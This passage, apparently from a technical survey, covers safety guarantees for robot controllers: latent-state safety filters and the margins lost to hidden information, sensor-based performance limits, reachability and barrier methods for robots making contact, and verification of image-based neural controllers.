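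Their theorem uses a barrier function φ of the latent state z. If φ satisfies the barrier condition on the latent model, then on the real system it satisfies

dφ/dt ≥ −α φ − Lγ,

where L is now the fastest rate at which φ can change with z. At φ = −Lγ/α the right-hand side is zero, so φ can fall no further. The latent model's error therefore costs a margin of Lγ/α.

Lutkus and colleagues illustrate this with two vehicles that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The encoder reduces six state variables to three: the two coordinates of the relative position and the heading of the controlled vehicle. An unmodelled disturbance of up to 1 unit per second gives γ = 1. With L = 1 and α = 2, the margin is 0.5, so the filter enforces a separation of 5 units. In simulation, the controlled vehicle reached its goal without coming closer than 4.5 units to the other vehicle, even though the disturbance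 always pushed them toward each other.

The encoder in this example is a formula that Lutkus and colleagues chose by hand, and it keeps the separation that defines safety. For other encoders, under their theorem, a latent state counts as safe only if no unsafe physical state maps to it. The theorem therefore remains valid when the encoder drops important information, but there may be no safe latent states left. Lutkus and colleagues leave control from images to future work.

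### A failure that no latent monitor can detect

A fiber is the set of physical states x that share one latent state z, such as carts at the same distance but with different speeds. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues ask when losing such distinctions makes a safety certificate impossible. They define a certificate as a function φ(z) that does not exceed the true safety value h(x) at any reachable state, so φ(z) ≥ 0 implies that the robot is safe.

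Their counterexample has two coordinates:

dx₁/dt = u + c x₂

dx₂/dt = b x₁ − a x₂

The encoder keeps only x₁, so z = x₁, but true safety depends on both coordinates through h = 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂. The hidden coordinate x₂ does not affect x₁ when c = 0, and it grows when a is negative.

For example, let ℓ = 0.5 and a = −1, and let the controller always apply u = 0. Two runs start at x₁ = 0. In the first, x₂ starts at 0 and stays there, so h is always 1. In the second, x₂ starts at 0.1 and grows as 0.1eᵗ. The safety value is then h = 1 − 0.05eᵗ, which becomes negative after about 3 s and keeps falling.

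The latent state and the control are both 0 throughout both runs. A certificate would need a value φ(0) that never exceeds h in either run, but h eventually falls below any fixed number in the second run, so no certificate exists. A monitor that remembers the whole history of z and u does no better, because the two histories are identical. Checking the latent model's predictions doesn't help either, because the model dz/dt = u is exactly right in both runs, so γ is zero.

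This result relies on three properties of the hidden coordinate: it never affects the latent state, it is unstable, and h falls without limit as it grows. To show that the third is necessary, Mootz and colleagues replace ℓx₂ in the formula for h with ℓ tanh(x₂). Because tanh never exceeds 1, the hidden coordinate can now reduce h by at most ℓ. The function φ = 1 − z − ℓ never exceeds h, so it is a certificate, and the robot regains its guarantee even though x₂ is still invisible and growing. The robot loses part of its working range, however. With ℓ = 0.5, the filter has to keep z at or below 0.5, although states up to z = 1 would be safe if x₂ were zero.

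If c is not zero, the hidden coordinate affects the motion of z, and a filter can calculate it as x₂ = (dz/dt − u)/c. When c is close to zero, this calculation greatly magnifies errors in dz/dt. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.05 in dz/dt becomes an error of 5 in x₂. The cart's speed is easier to recover because it directly changes the distance from one image to the next, but the 0.1 m camera error in the first section still made the speed estimate useless over a fifteenth of a second.

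### The margin for hidden information

If a is positive, the hidden coordinate settles instead of growing, and a certificate with a margin is possible. Mootz and colleagues measure the effect of the hidden information with the fiber defect D. They choose one reference state on each fiber, and D is the largest amount by which h at any reachable state can fall below h at the reference state on the same fiber. For a cart whose encoder omits speed, we can use the value function d − v²/(2b) as h and a stationary cart as the reference. D is then the braking distance from top speed, which is 2.25 m for the 3 m/s cart in the first section and infinite if speed has no limit.

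Suppose that D is finite on every fiber and φ is no higher than h at the reference states. The result of Lutkus and colleagues keeps φ above −Lγ/α, and h at the actual state can be at most D lower than φ. True safety therefore always satisfies

h ≥ −(Lγ/α + D).

With L = 1, γ = 0.05, α = 0.5 and D = 0.2, model error accounts for 0.1 and hidden information for 0.2, so h never falls below −0.3. Because h may still be negative, the filter has to enforce φ ≥ 0.3 instead of φ ≥ 0 to guarantee safety. Model error can then push φ down to 0.2 at worst, and h can be at most 0.2 below φ because of variation within a fiber, so h stays at or above zero. The controller must also be able to satisfy the barrier condition at this new boundary, which needs a separate check.

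A better latent model reduces the first part of the margin but not the second. If γ fell to zero in this example, the filter would still need a margin of 0.2.

A finite defect may still be too large to guarantee safety. Mootz and colleagues show this with their two-coordinate system. They hold x₁ at 0.5 and start x₂ anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. With b = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, the hidden coordinate x₂ approaches 0.5/a. At a = 0.8, the worst true safety value is 0.1. At a = 0.25, x₂ approaches 2 and the worst true safety value approaches −0.5. The latent barrier 1 − z is 0.5 in both cases, so its value alone does not show that the second system is unsafe.

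### A test with learned encoders

Mootz and colleagues estimated both margins for learned encoders on a simulated cartpole, a cart that balances a pole while staying on a 4 m track. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of rotation. The safety function is h = 1 − |p|/2, where p is the cart's position in metres from the centre, so h is 1 in the middle of the track and 0 at either end.

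Each encoder compressed the four variables to two. The plain encoders learned to predict the latent motion and to imitate an expert controller. The others were also trained so that a linear formula could recover the cart's position from the latent state. Mootz and colleagues trained 30 of each kind, in pairs, with both encoders in a pair sharing a random seed.

A bound was usable if the filter could still accept some latent states after applying the estimated margin. The comparison excludes one plain encoder because it let the cart leave the track.

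| | Plain encoders | Encoders trained to keep position |
|---|---|---|
| Error in recovered cart position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Mean estimated model error γ | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Mean margin for model error, with α = 4 | 0.195 | 0.345 |
| Median estimated fiber defect D | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The encoders with usable bounds had a larger average model error, so γ would have been a poor guide for choosing an encoder. The fiber defect separated the two groups without overlap. A defect of 0.8 means that positions about 1.6 m apart can share nearly the same latent state. For a typical plain encoder, the two margins add to about 1, the highest value h can take, so the filter can certify nothing.

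The choice of α also affected how many encoders had a usable bound. Of the 30 encoders trained to keep position, 3 had one at α = 1, 19 at α = 2 and all 30 at α = 8. None of the plain encoders had one at any of these values.

The cart stayed on the track with 59 of the 60 encoders, including 29 plain ones. A count of failures would have made the two groups look almost equally safe. The plain encoders' controllers worked in these runs, but the theorem gave no reason for their success and no guarantee that it would continue. In the one failed run, the cart reached the end of the track while the latent barrier's value was still 0.26.

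This test does not certify any of the encoders. Mootz and colleagues estimated γ and D from samples and did not build a safety filter. Their encoders received the physical state, not images. D is harder to estimate for a robot that has only cameras, because it depends on the true state. A later paper replaces D with an overlap measure computed from recorded outcomes.

### Limits that hold for every controller

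Theorems about fibers concern states that an encoder cannot distinguish at all. More often, a noisy sensor distinguishes two states some of the time. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Finite Reliability Representations*, measure how distinguishable two states are by the total variation distance between the distributions of readings they produce. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

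Suppose a cart is equally likely to be 0.95 m or 1.05 m from the wall, and its sensor has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The total variation distance between the two distributions of readings is about 0.38, so any rule that guesses the position from one reading is wrong at least 31 per cent of the time. A safety filter can avoid guessing by braking in both cases. But Gaussian noise is unbounded, so any finite margin leaves some chance of failure. Yoon and Kim also prove that adding independent noise never makes two situations easier to distinguish. Likewise, an encoder cannot restore a distinction that the image has lost.

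Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, convert a sensor's information into a ceiling on performance. Let q be the best success rate that a robot can achieve without its sensor, by following a fixed plan. Let I be the mutual information between the reading and the state, which measures how much the reading reveals. For a single decision, the success rate p of any controller must satisfy

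p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I.

Suppose an obstacle blocks either the left or the right side of a corridor, with equal probability. Without a sensor the robot succeeds half the time, so q = 0.5. A sensor that correctly reports the blocked side 80 per cent of the time provides I = 0.193 nats (0.28 bits). The largest p that satisfies the inequality is then 0.8, which the robot achieves by avoiding the side the sensor reports as blocked. A larger neural network or more computing power cannot improve on this.

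The ceiling depends on the task as well as the sensor. In one example from Majumdar and colleagues, a robot has to reach a goal without entering a neighbouring patch of lava. Moving left once and then right twice works from every starting position, so the robot doesn't need a sensor. This fixed plan earns an average reward of 3.425, and the calculated ceiling for a sensor that provides no information is 3.5.

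Their most realistic example is a simulated robot that chooses one of ten paths through six randomly placed obstacles. With a depth sensor that measures along 5 rays, no controller can avoid a collision more than 79 per cent of the time, a limit that holds with 95 per cent confidence. A neural network with a 50-ray sensor succeeded about 86 per cent of the time. This shows that the denser sensor is better for the task. Trials of a few controllers could not have shown this, because they might have left out a better controller for the 5-ray sensor.

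A ceiling of this kind can only rule out a guarantee. The 79 per cent is an average over random obstacle layouts, and there may be no controller that reaches it. The calculation requires a formula for the probability of every sensor reading in every state. Such formulas exist for simple depth sensors, but not for photographs of a cluttered kitchen. Majumdar and colleagues also require a finite list of actions, and their method for longer tasks has to go through every sequence of them.

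### Which hidden quantities rule out a guarantee

For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues give a test that engineers can apply before training a controller. If two states differ only in a direction that never affects the latent state, the controller receives the same information and applies the same control in both cases, so the difference between the states evolves as if there were no controller. If the difference fades, a finite margin is enough to account for it, provided that the starting states and the visible part of the motion stay bounded. If the difference grows exponentially and h depends on it, then under mild conditions no continuous certificate exists, even for a controller that remembers the whole latent history. A growing difference is harmless if it does not affect h.

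This test doesn't cover quantities that drift without growing exponentially, but such quantities can also rule out a certificate. On the cartpole, Mootz and colleagues tried an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and rate of rotation. They compared a cart that starts at rest in the centre with one that starts 1.5 m away, moving at 0.5 m/s. The poles and latent states move identically, but the carts leave the track at opposite ends, after 9.0 s and 1.8 s.

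Most physical quantities have limits, so an infinite fiber defect is rarer in a real robot than in a model. A finite margin can still be too large to leave room to work. For a cart whose encoder discards speed, the 2.25 m margin may be acceptable in a warehouse, but it rules out any guarantee if the cart has to stop within a metre of a shelf.

A better encoder can help only if the missing information is in the images. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues distinguish information the encoder drops from information the observation never contained. Training can cause the encoder to drop information, because an encoder that learns only to predict its next latent state can achieve a perfect score while discarding every unstable part of the motion. A second encoder, trained on safety labels, can recover such information from the same images.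 It cannot recover information the images never contained, and this gap has also made latent filters fail on real robots. For example, a photograph of a closed box does not show how heavy it is, so a robot with a weight limit needs another sensor, such as a force sensor in its wrist.

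## Theorems for robots that make and break contact

Contact makes safety hard to prove even when the robot's exact state is known. The differential equation behind the value function applies to a system that moves smoothly, follows a single model and has one future for each choice of control and disturbance. A robot that touches things can violate all three conditions. Some researchers have added jumps to reachability analysis, and others describe contact with equations that don't list every case separately. Both approaches have produced proofs, but mostly for systems much simpler than a robot hand holding a cup.

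### What contact breaks

Many robot models treat objects as rigid. In these models, two colliding objects separate at their approach speed multiplied by a coefficient of restitution. With a coefficient of 0.5, a cart that hits a wall at 2 m/s rebounds at 1 m/s. Its velocity jumps by 3 m/s, and the reset map for this impact reverses the velocity and halves it.

A robot that makes and breaks contact also needs many models instead of one. In *Lyapunov stability analysis of rigid body systems with multiple contacts*, Várkonyi (2022) lists what a contact point can do when a body moves in a plane. It can separate from the surface, stick to it, or slide in either direction, and the contact forces obey different equations in each case. Five contact points therefore have up to 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, or modes, or up to 3⁵ = 243 if both sliding directions count as one state. Geometry excludes some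 modes, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of contact points.

Finally, the model may not determine what happens next. *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous Frictional Impact* (Halm and Posa, 2021) gives the example of a phone that falls flat, so two corners hit the floor together. If the model resolves both impacts at once, the phone comes to rest. If one corner lands slightly earlier, the phone pivots about the other. Robots can rarely measure such small timing differences, and simulators commonly pick one outcome by a fixed rule. Even a single impact law can allow several outcomes. When a two-legged walking model takes a step with 156° between its legs, one standard law allows the trailing foot to lift off, slide or come to rest.

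Halm and Posa propose a model that produces the whole set of plausible outcomes of an impact. In the model, impulses build up at the contact points at any relative rate until no point is moving into its surface. They prove that a solution always exists and that every impact ends after a total impulse proportional to the initial speed. The proof relies on impacts losing kinetic energy and excludes objects jammed between immovable surfaces. Their earlier paper, *Modeling and Analysis of Non-unique Behaviors in Multiple Frictional Impacts* (2019), contained the first such guarantee for a model that produces a set of outcomes.

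A controller that is safe for every outcome in the set is safe no matter which corner of the phone lands first. It may be too cautious, because the set can include outcomes that never occur. Adding noise to an average prediction is a poor substitute for the set, because if the phone could tip left or right, averaging the two gives neither outcome but a phone lying flat.

### Carrying the value function across a jump

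Choi, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Computation of Regions of Attraction for Hybrid Limit Cycles Using Reachability*, extended HJ reachability to systems with reset maps. If R(s) is the state just after an impact from state s, their rule is

V(s) = V(R(s)).

The robot moves to R(s) immediately, so its prospects are those of R(s). Away from the impact states, the usual equation still applies.

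Suppose the cart may now touch the wall but must not roll back over a ledge 0.5 m away from it. The margin is 0.5 − d, where d is the distance to the wall. The cart rebounds at half its impact speed and can brake at 2 m/s². A cart that leaves the wall at speed w needs w²/4 metres to stop, so its value just after the impact is 0.5 − w²/4. If it hits the wall at 3 m/s, it rebounds at 1.5 m/s and has a value of 0.5 − 0.5625, or about −0.06. Under the rule, the state just before the impact has the same value. The highest safe impact speed is about 2.83 m/s.

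The ordinary calculation then works backwards from the wall. A cart 0.25 m away and moving at 3 m/s can't avoid the impact, but full braking slows it to 2.83 m/s by then, so the value of its starting state is exactly zero.

On a grid, the states before and after an impact may be far apart, so the difference between neighbouring values doesn't capture the jump. Choi and colleagues' solver takes its usual backward step and then copies values across the reset map. They found that the copying adds essentially no computing time.

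Borquez, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems with Controlled and Forced Transitions*, extended the method to several modes. Each mode has its own equation of motion and a domain in which it applies. When the state leaves that domain, the system must switch, as when a jumping robot leaves the ground. Other switches are optional, such as a change from walking to crawling. For a state s in mode q, the safety Bellman equation from the first section becomes, without disturbances,

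V(s, q) = min{ ℓ(s), max[ max over a of V(f_q(s, a), q), max over switches of V(R(s), q′) ] }.

Here f_q predicts the next state in mode q, and q′ is the mode after a switch. The robot can choose the best action in its current mode or the best available switch. Outside the mode's domain it has to switch, so the calculation uses only the values after a forced switch.

The same approach can find the states from which a robot can reach a goal. In one example, a simulated robot dog walks at 3 m/s and crawls at 1 m/s, and has to crawl under a table 1 m wide. It can reach the goal from 7 m away within 3 s by walking for 1 s, crawling for 1 s and walking for 1 s more. The solver found this plan without being given the order of the gaits.

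Borquez and colleagues also point out that a forced switch can have an uncertain result, and the calculation then uses the worst possible one. If the cart's coefficient of restitution could be anything up to 0.6, the highest safe impact speed would fall from 2.83 to 2.36 m/s. In principle, the calculation could use the sets of outcomes from Halm and Posa's model in the same way.

The computing time grows with the square of the number of modes and exponentially with the number of state variables. Going from 4 modes to 243 would therefore multiply it by about 3,700 if the solver had to consider switches between all of them. Even with faster computers, no algorithm can compute the exact reachable sets of every hybrid system. One difficulty is that infinitely many impacts can occur in a finite time, which engineers call Zeno behaviour. If a ball's first bounce lasts 1 s and each later one lasts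 half as long, all its bounces are over after 2 s. Borquez and colleagues avoid this by using a finite time step, which makes their value function approximate.

### Walkers, jumpers and a quadruped

Choi and colleagues applied their grid method to regions of attraction, the states from which a robot can return to a steady walking gait. Their simplest walking model is a rimless wheel, whose spokes hit the ground one after another as it rolls downhill. The model has two state variables and an exact solution against which the method can be checked. The method recovered the entire region within a few minutes, while an earlier method based on polynomials had found only part of it.

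They also tested a simulated walker with two legs and a motor between them. Its state has four variables. The calculation covered 1.5 s of motion, or about two steps, and took roughly 36 hours on a grid of 22 million points. The resulting controller recovered from disturbances that the standard controller could not handle, sometimes by putting a foot down early and using the impact to regain the gait. The calculation required a reference gait, a controller that works close to that gait, and a formula for the foot's impact with the ground.

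In a 2023 paper, Borquez and colleagues computed how a one-legged jumper with four state variables could reach a raised platform. The computation took 7.5 minutes for a horizon of 0.8 s. An older method, which repeats the calculation for each mode until the results agree, took 15.6 minutes.

In a second paper, published in September 2026, Borquez and colleagues add a safety filter. The filter first checks any switch that the main controller proposes. If the value after the switch would be negative, the filter makes the best available switch instead, or stays in the current mode if that is safer. It then checks the continuous action. The proof follows from the definition of V, because a non-negative value means that at least one available option keeps the value non-negative.

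The paper tests this filter on a simulated jumper that has to clear obstacles taller than its leg. The jumper can push only while its foot is on the ground, so the filter must correct a bad jump before take-off. Of the two proposed controllers, one moves straight ahead and the other hops too low. In the reported runs, the filter got the jumper over the obstacles with both controllers, and each check took about 0.16 ms.

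A robot with a job to do must reach its goal as well as stay safe. The 2026 paper therefore proves a reach-avoid theorem, which identifies the states from which a robot can reach a goal in time without entering the failure set on the way, despite any disturbance within its range. Borquez and colleagues used the theorem to guide a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints, around poles, over a slope, under a low bar and across slippery ground.

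The model behind this plan has only four continuous variables: two for position, one for heading and one for forward speed. Its four modes are gaits suited to different parts of the course. The calculation took about 7 hours for a horizon of 90 s, and the robot then needed about 1 ms to look up each decision. The obstacle positions had to be known in advance, and a motion-capture system tracked the robot.

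This model leaves out the forces at the feet. A separate controller moves the legs, and a disturbance of up to 0.5 m/s has to account for slipping, tracking errors and everything else the model omits. The theorem therefore covers the choice of path and gait, and applies to the whole robot only while the combined error stays within 0.5 m/s.

Borquez and colleagues simulated their planner near the limit, running 100 trials at each of three disturbance levels. They compared it with model predictive control (MPC), both with and without a barrier function. MPC repeatedly optimises a short stretch of future motion.

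| Planner | Collision-free share of runs that reached the goal, at 0 / 0.2 / 0.4 m/s |
|---|---|
| Reach-avoid planner | 100 / 99 / 81% |
| MPC | 99 / 84 / 48% |
| MPC with a barrier function | 100 / 90 / 44% |

At 0.4 m/s, the added disturbance and the model's own errors could together exceed 0.5 m/s, which is outside the theorem's assumptions. The collisions averaged about 5 cm deep, within the error that Borquez and colleagues expect from a 10 cm grid. A wider margin around obstacles could cover the grid error but not a larger disturbance.

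The real robot completed all 10 reported trials without a collision, even though people pushed and dragged it. When someone pulled it back towards the low bar, it switched to crawling again. These trials show that the planner works outside simulation, but ten successes cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 26 per cent.

### One condition in place of many modes

A *complementarity condition* describes contact without a list of modes. At each contact point, the gap φ and the normal force γ must satisfy

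φ ≥ 0, γ ≥ 0, γφ = 0.

At each contact, a force can act only when the gap is closed. A computer can solve these conditions together with the equations of motion to find which contacts are active. Ten contacts need ten such conditions, even though they allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of open and closed contacts before friction is considered.

The disadvantage is a sharp corner at the moment of contact, where the force has no well-defined rate of change. Methods that rely on rates of change, including most barrier-function filters, therefore need a smoother model. A common remedy is to replace the last condition with

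γφ = κ,

where κ is a small positive number. The force then rises gradually as the gap closes. With κ = 10⁻⁴ in units of newtons times metres, the force is 0.1 N at a gap of 1 mm and 0.25 N at 0.4 mm. A smaller κ confines the force to smaller gaps and makes the model more like rigid contact.

### A limit on smoothed contact force

*Safety-Critical Control for Smoothed Implicit Contact Dynamics* (Lee, Kim and Sloth, May 2026) presents a safety filter for such models. The failure set consists of contact forces γ above a limit γ_max, so the barrier function is h = γ_max − γ. The filter enforces the discrete-time condition from the first section, which requires the next value of h to be at least (1 − α) times the current one.

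The next force has no explicit formula, because it comes from solving the contact conditions. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate it for the proposed action u₀ and estimate the effect of a small change in action with a straight line:

predicted h(u) = h(u₀) + J(u − u₀).

J is the rate at which the next margin changes with the action. The filter picks the action closest to u₀ whose predicted margin is large enough. But the true relation is curved, so the force can be higher than predicted.

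Suppose the limit is 0.25 N, the current force is 0.20 N and α is 0.95. The next margin must be at least 0.0025 N, so the filter allows a predicted force of up to 0.2475 N. If the predicted force is 0.2475 N but the prediction is 0.003 N too low, the actual force is 0.2505 N, which exceeds the limit.

A tightened filter adds an allowance δ to the required margin. Lee and colleagues prove that if the force never exceeds its prediction by more than δ, the smoothed model obeys the original condition. In the example, an allowance of 0.0005 N lowers the highest predicted force the filter permits to 0.247 N. The weakness is that δ comes from simulated runs near the force limit rather than a derived bound, so it applies only to the kinds of motion those runs covered.

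In one test with a box on a flat surface and a force limit of 0.25 N, Lee and colleagues tried four values of κ, and only 10⁻⁴ kept the force within the limit. Both larger and smaller values led to violations, even though a smaller κ makes the straight-line prediction more accurate.

The reason is that the filter's actions, and with them the gap, also change with κ. Since γ = κ/φ, halving κ halves the force if the gap stays the same. But if the gap shrinks to a quarter of its former size, the force doubles. In general, let A be the percentage change in the gap for each 1 per cent change in κ. Then

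dh/d(log κ) = γ(A − 1).

A smaller κ increases the safety margin if A is below 1 and reduces it if A is above 1. A can differ between robots and along a single motion, so finding the best κ requires testing. In a simulated hopping robot, for example, the margin grew steadily as κ increased. Lee and colleagues choose κ by simulating each candidate near the force limit and comparing its predicted margins with its errors.

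They tested the filters on four simulated systems:

| System | Force limit | Peak force without filter | Peak with standard CBF | Peak with tightened CBF | Violation rate with standard CBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box contact | 0.25 | 0.3033 | 0.2502 | 0.2497 | 34.5% |
| Pushing a box | 0.245 | 0.3249 | 0.2450 | 0.2450 | 26.0% |
| Pivoting a box | 0.9 | 1.0890 | 0.9026 | 0.8851 | 5.3% |
| Hopping robot | 1.3 | 1.4017 | 1.3117 | 1.2225 | 3.3% |

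The standard CBF exceeded the limit in all four systems, though in the pushing task by too little to show at four decimal places. The tightened version removed all the observed violations and completed the pivoting and hopping tasks, which the standard version did not. The standard CBF's excess forces were below 1 per cent of the limit, so it had already removed most of the danger. In the pushing task, an error allowance that covered 85 per cent of the sampled errors left some violations, and one that covered 90 per cent left none. These were single deterministic runs for each filter, so they don't provide a failure rate.

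All these forces belong to the smoothed model. To extend the guarantee to unsmoothed contact, the filter needs a second allowance for the difference between the two models. Lee and colleagues derive one from the change in momentum:

δ_smooth = (m / T) × (v_max − v_min).

Here m is the largest effective mass at the contact, T is the length of a time step, and v_max and v_min bound the velocity just after contact in both models. Lee and colleagues did not test this extension.

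The bound can be very loose. For an effective mass of 1 kg, a time step of 10 ms and a velocity range of 0.1 m/s, it is 10 N, several times the highest limit in the table. Even for a 0.01 kg box, it would be 0.1 N, or 40 per cent of a 0.25 N limit. Shorter time steps loosen the bound further, because the same change in momentum then implies a larger average force. With 1 ms steps, the bound for 1 kg rises to 100 N. A useful guarantee for unsmoothed contact would therefore need a much tighter estimate of how far the two models can differ.

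### Barrier functions for systems with jumps

Smoothing is unnecessary if a barrier function takes the jump into account directly. It must then satisfy its usual condition between impacts, and an impact from any safe state must lead to another safe state:

h(R(s)) ≥ 0 whenever h(s) ≥ 0.

For the cart between the wall and the ledge, a valid barrier has to limit the speed at which the cart reaches the wall, as the value function does. The distance to the ledge, h = 0.5 − d, passes the test at the wall because an impact does not change it. But a cart that rebounds at 2 m/s needs 1 m to stop, so it will cross the ledge even at full braking.

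In November 2026, Jirwankar, Ochoa and colleagues presented a general theory of this kind in *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems*. It allows several barrier functions at once, impacts with more than one possible outcome, and states that wrap around, such as angles. Their safety filter can change the control between impacts and at impact.

The basic theorem covers every solution of the model but does not prove that a solution exists. Rigid-body models of contact with friction sometimes have none, a problem known as Painlevé's paradox. Jirwankar and colleagues give further conditions under which solutions exist and continue indefinitely. In their only example, a pendulum hits a wall, and the controller sets both the force on the pendulum as it swings and the coefficient of restitution when it hits. Few robots can control how strongly they rebound, so most would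 have to satisfy the jump condition without doing so.

*Safety Control of Impulsive Systems with Control Barrier Functions and Adaptive Gains* (Liu and Ni, 2025) simulates a robot arm whose state can jump. The filter adjusts its response based on the size of the jump and the distance from the safety boundary. Both approaches still require someone to find a barrier function that suits the robot. The grid method computes one automatically but can handle only a few variables.

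### Proofs that a robot stays near a resting position

Some contact tasks require a robot or object to stay where it is, such as a foot on a slope or a box held between two fingers. A *Lyapunov function* can prove that it will. Like energy, the function is lowest at the resting position, and it never increases as the system moves. The system therefore cannot reach any state with a higher value than its starting state. If every failure state has a higher value, the proof of stability also proves safety.

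Computers can search for such functions among polynomials. It is hard to check directly that a polynomial is never negative, but easy if it is a sum of squares. For example, x² + 2xy + 2y² is never negative because it equals (x + y)² + y². Posa, Tobenkin and Tedrake used this idea to verify systems with impacts and friction, and Várkonyi reports that all their successful examples had one contact point. When Várkonyi tried the method on a rigid body resting on two points in a plane, it found no certificate.

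Várkonyi solved some of these two-contact cases by relaxing the energy condition. The function may rise while the body is in the air, as long as it is below its earlier value after the next impact. The proof can also combine several functions, including the ordinary mechanical energy. For a body on a 30° slope with impacts that don't rebound, the method verified stability for a significant part of the conditions already known to be stable. On a 20° slope with slight rebounds, it verified stability over a much larger range of conditions than an earlier function built by hand.

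This body has six state variables. The calculation treats the forces in each mode as constant, which is accurate only close to the resting position, and Várkonyi does not formally prove that the result carries over to the exact equations. *Lyapunov stability of a rigid body with two frictional contacts* (2016) points out that such methods cannot show that a position is unstable, so a failed search is inconclusive.

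*Stabilization of Complementarity Systems via Contact-Aware Controllers* (Aydinoglu, Sieg and colleagues, 2020) handles more contacts by excluding impacts. In its models, the motion and the gaps depend linearly on the state, the control and the contact forces. For example, a cart that presses 1 cm into a soft wall with a stiffness of 100 N/m is pushed back with a force of 1 N. The force grows with depth, so the velocity never jumps.

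Their controller uses both the state x and the measured contact forces λ:

u = Kx + Lλ.

A computer searches for the matrices K and L together with a Lyapunov function that depends on x and λ. The function changes form as contacts open and close, but the search does not have to list the modes. An earlier paper, *Contact-Aware Controller Design for Complementarity Systems* (2019), introduced this approach for models in which the state uniquely determines the forces. The later paper also covers friction models in which several combinations of forces are possible, if they all produce the same motion.

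If a controller responds instantly to contact force, the contact model can have no solution or infinitely many. Suppose the model requires the contact force λ and the quantity x + u + λ to both be at least zero, with at least one of them equal to zero. If the controller sets u = −λ, the second quantity becomes x. There is then no solution when x is negative, and any λ ≥ 0 is a solution when x is zero. Real controllers cannot respond instantly, so Aydinoglu and colleagues include a delay in the model, which removes the problem.

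Their largest example has eight state variables and ten contacts. They also tested the method on a real cart that balances a pole between soft walls. The proofs concern stability around one position, and a linear model of a real robot is accurate only near that position. Finding a controller is also much harder than checking one, because the search is nonconvex and may miss a solution that exists.

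### What has been proved, and for how large a system

| Work | What the proof covers | Largest example with contact |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | return to a walking gait, with impacts | 4 state variables, simulated |
| Borquez and colleagues | reaching a goal without failure, with changes of mode | 4 state variables and 4 modes, real quadruped |
| Lee and colleagues | a limit on smoothed contact force, if the prediction error stays within its allowance | four simulated tasks, including a hopping robot |
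| Jirwankar and colleagues | staying in a safe set, with impacts | one pendulum and a wall |
| Várkonyi | staying near a resting position, with impacts and friction | 6 state variables and 2 contacts, calculation only |
| Aydinoglu and colleagues | stability near one position, without impacts | 8 state variables and 10 contacts, calculation only |

An arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, and a loose object it handles adds another 12. None of the examples in the table comes close to 26. The physical quadruped is more complicated than that, but its proof covers a model with four variables and treats the contact forces as a bounded disturbance. Hybrid reachability suits decisions about paths and gaits better than it suits the forces between a hand and an object.

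Most of these proofs also need accurate information about the contact. In the smoothed model with κ = 10⁻⁴, the force rises from 0.1 to 0.25 N as the gap shrinks by 0.6 mm. An error of that size in a camera's estimate of the gap could therefore hide a violation of a 0.25 N limit. A force sensor measures the force directly, and Aydinoglu and colleagues can design controllers that use it when the object's position is unknown. But the sensor gives no reading before contact, so a robot that must limit its first impact still has to locate the surface beforehand or approach slowly.

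## Computer-checked verification of controllers that use images

A neural network verifier takes a trained network and a set of possible inputs, and computes limits on what the network can output. Combined with the robot's equations of motion, it can prove that a controller keeps the robot out of the failure set. The input set is easy to state if the controller takes distance and speed, for example 10 to 11 m and 5 to 6 m/s. But if the controller takes images, the set has to contain every image the camera could return between 10 and 11 m, and nobody knows how to specify that set.

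### Sets of images

The simplest set contains one photograph and every copy whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a small amount. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slightly different camera angle can change every pixel. A pixel range wide enough to cover that change would include so many other images that the resulting limits would be useless.

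In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) consider every weighted average of one photograph of a parked aircraft and several altered copies. Their program tries to prove that, for all these images, the landmarks a network finds on the aircraft stay within a joint error limit. Such a proof covers one scene at one moment, whereas a safety proof for a robot must also cover how the view changes as the robot moves.

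The usual solution is a perception surrogate, a simpler model of the camera and scene. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version in which a neural network generates the images. The test case is an aircraft that taxis down a runway at 5 m/s in a flight simulator. A controller estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading error from a camera on the wing and steers the aircraft back towards the centre line.

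Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The generator's inputs are the position, the heading error and two latent variables, which account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as whether a centre-line dash is in view. The training data were 10,000 simulator images, each reduced to 8 × 16 grey pixels. Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input creates a single network with 4 inputs instead of the controller's 128, which an ordinary verifier can handle.

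The analysis then divided the states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier bounded the steering angle over all states in the cell and all permitted latent values. The analysis used these bounds and the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could occupy next. A cell is safe if no chain of such steps leads off the runway. The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting sideways position if its initial heading error is reasonably small. If it starts with a heading within 10° of straight, it settles near the centre line within 16 s.

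In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues worked out how wrong the perception network could be without causing a failure. They didn't generate any images. Suppose the cart from the first section, moving at 2 m/s, brakes once its distance reading falls below 1.3 m. It must start braking by a true distance of 1 m, so any reading below 1.3 m is acceptable there. At 3 m every reading is acceptable, because braking early is safe.

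Hsieh and colleagues centre each set of acceptable readings on the network's typical output, make the set as large as safety allows, and check the result with a program verifier. They then count how often the real network's output falls inside the set. In simulations of a lane-keeping car and a robot driving between rows of corn, more than 90 per cent of outputs did so in some conditions, but the match was poor in parts of the state space. They treat this count as statistical evidence and do not try to prove that the outputs always stay inside the set.

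### How rounding to cells can defeat a proof

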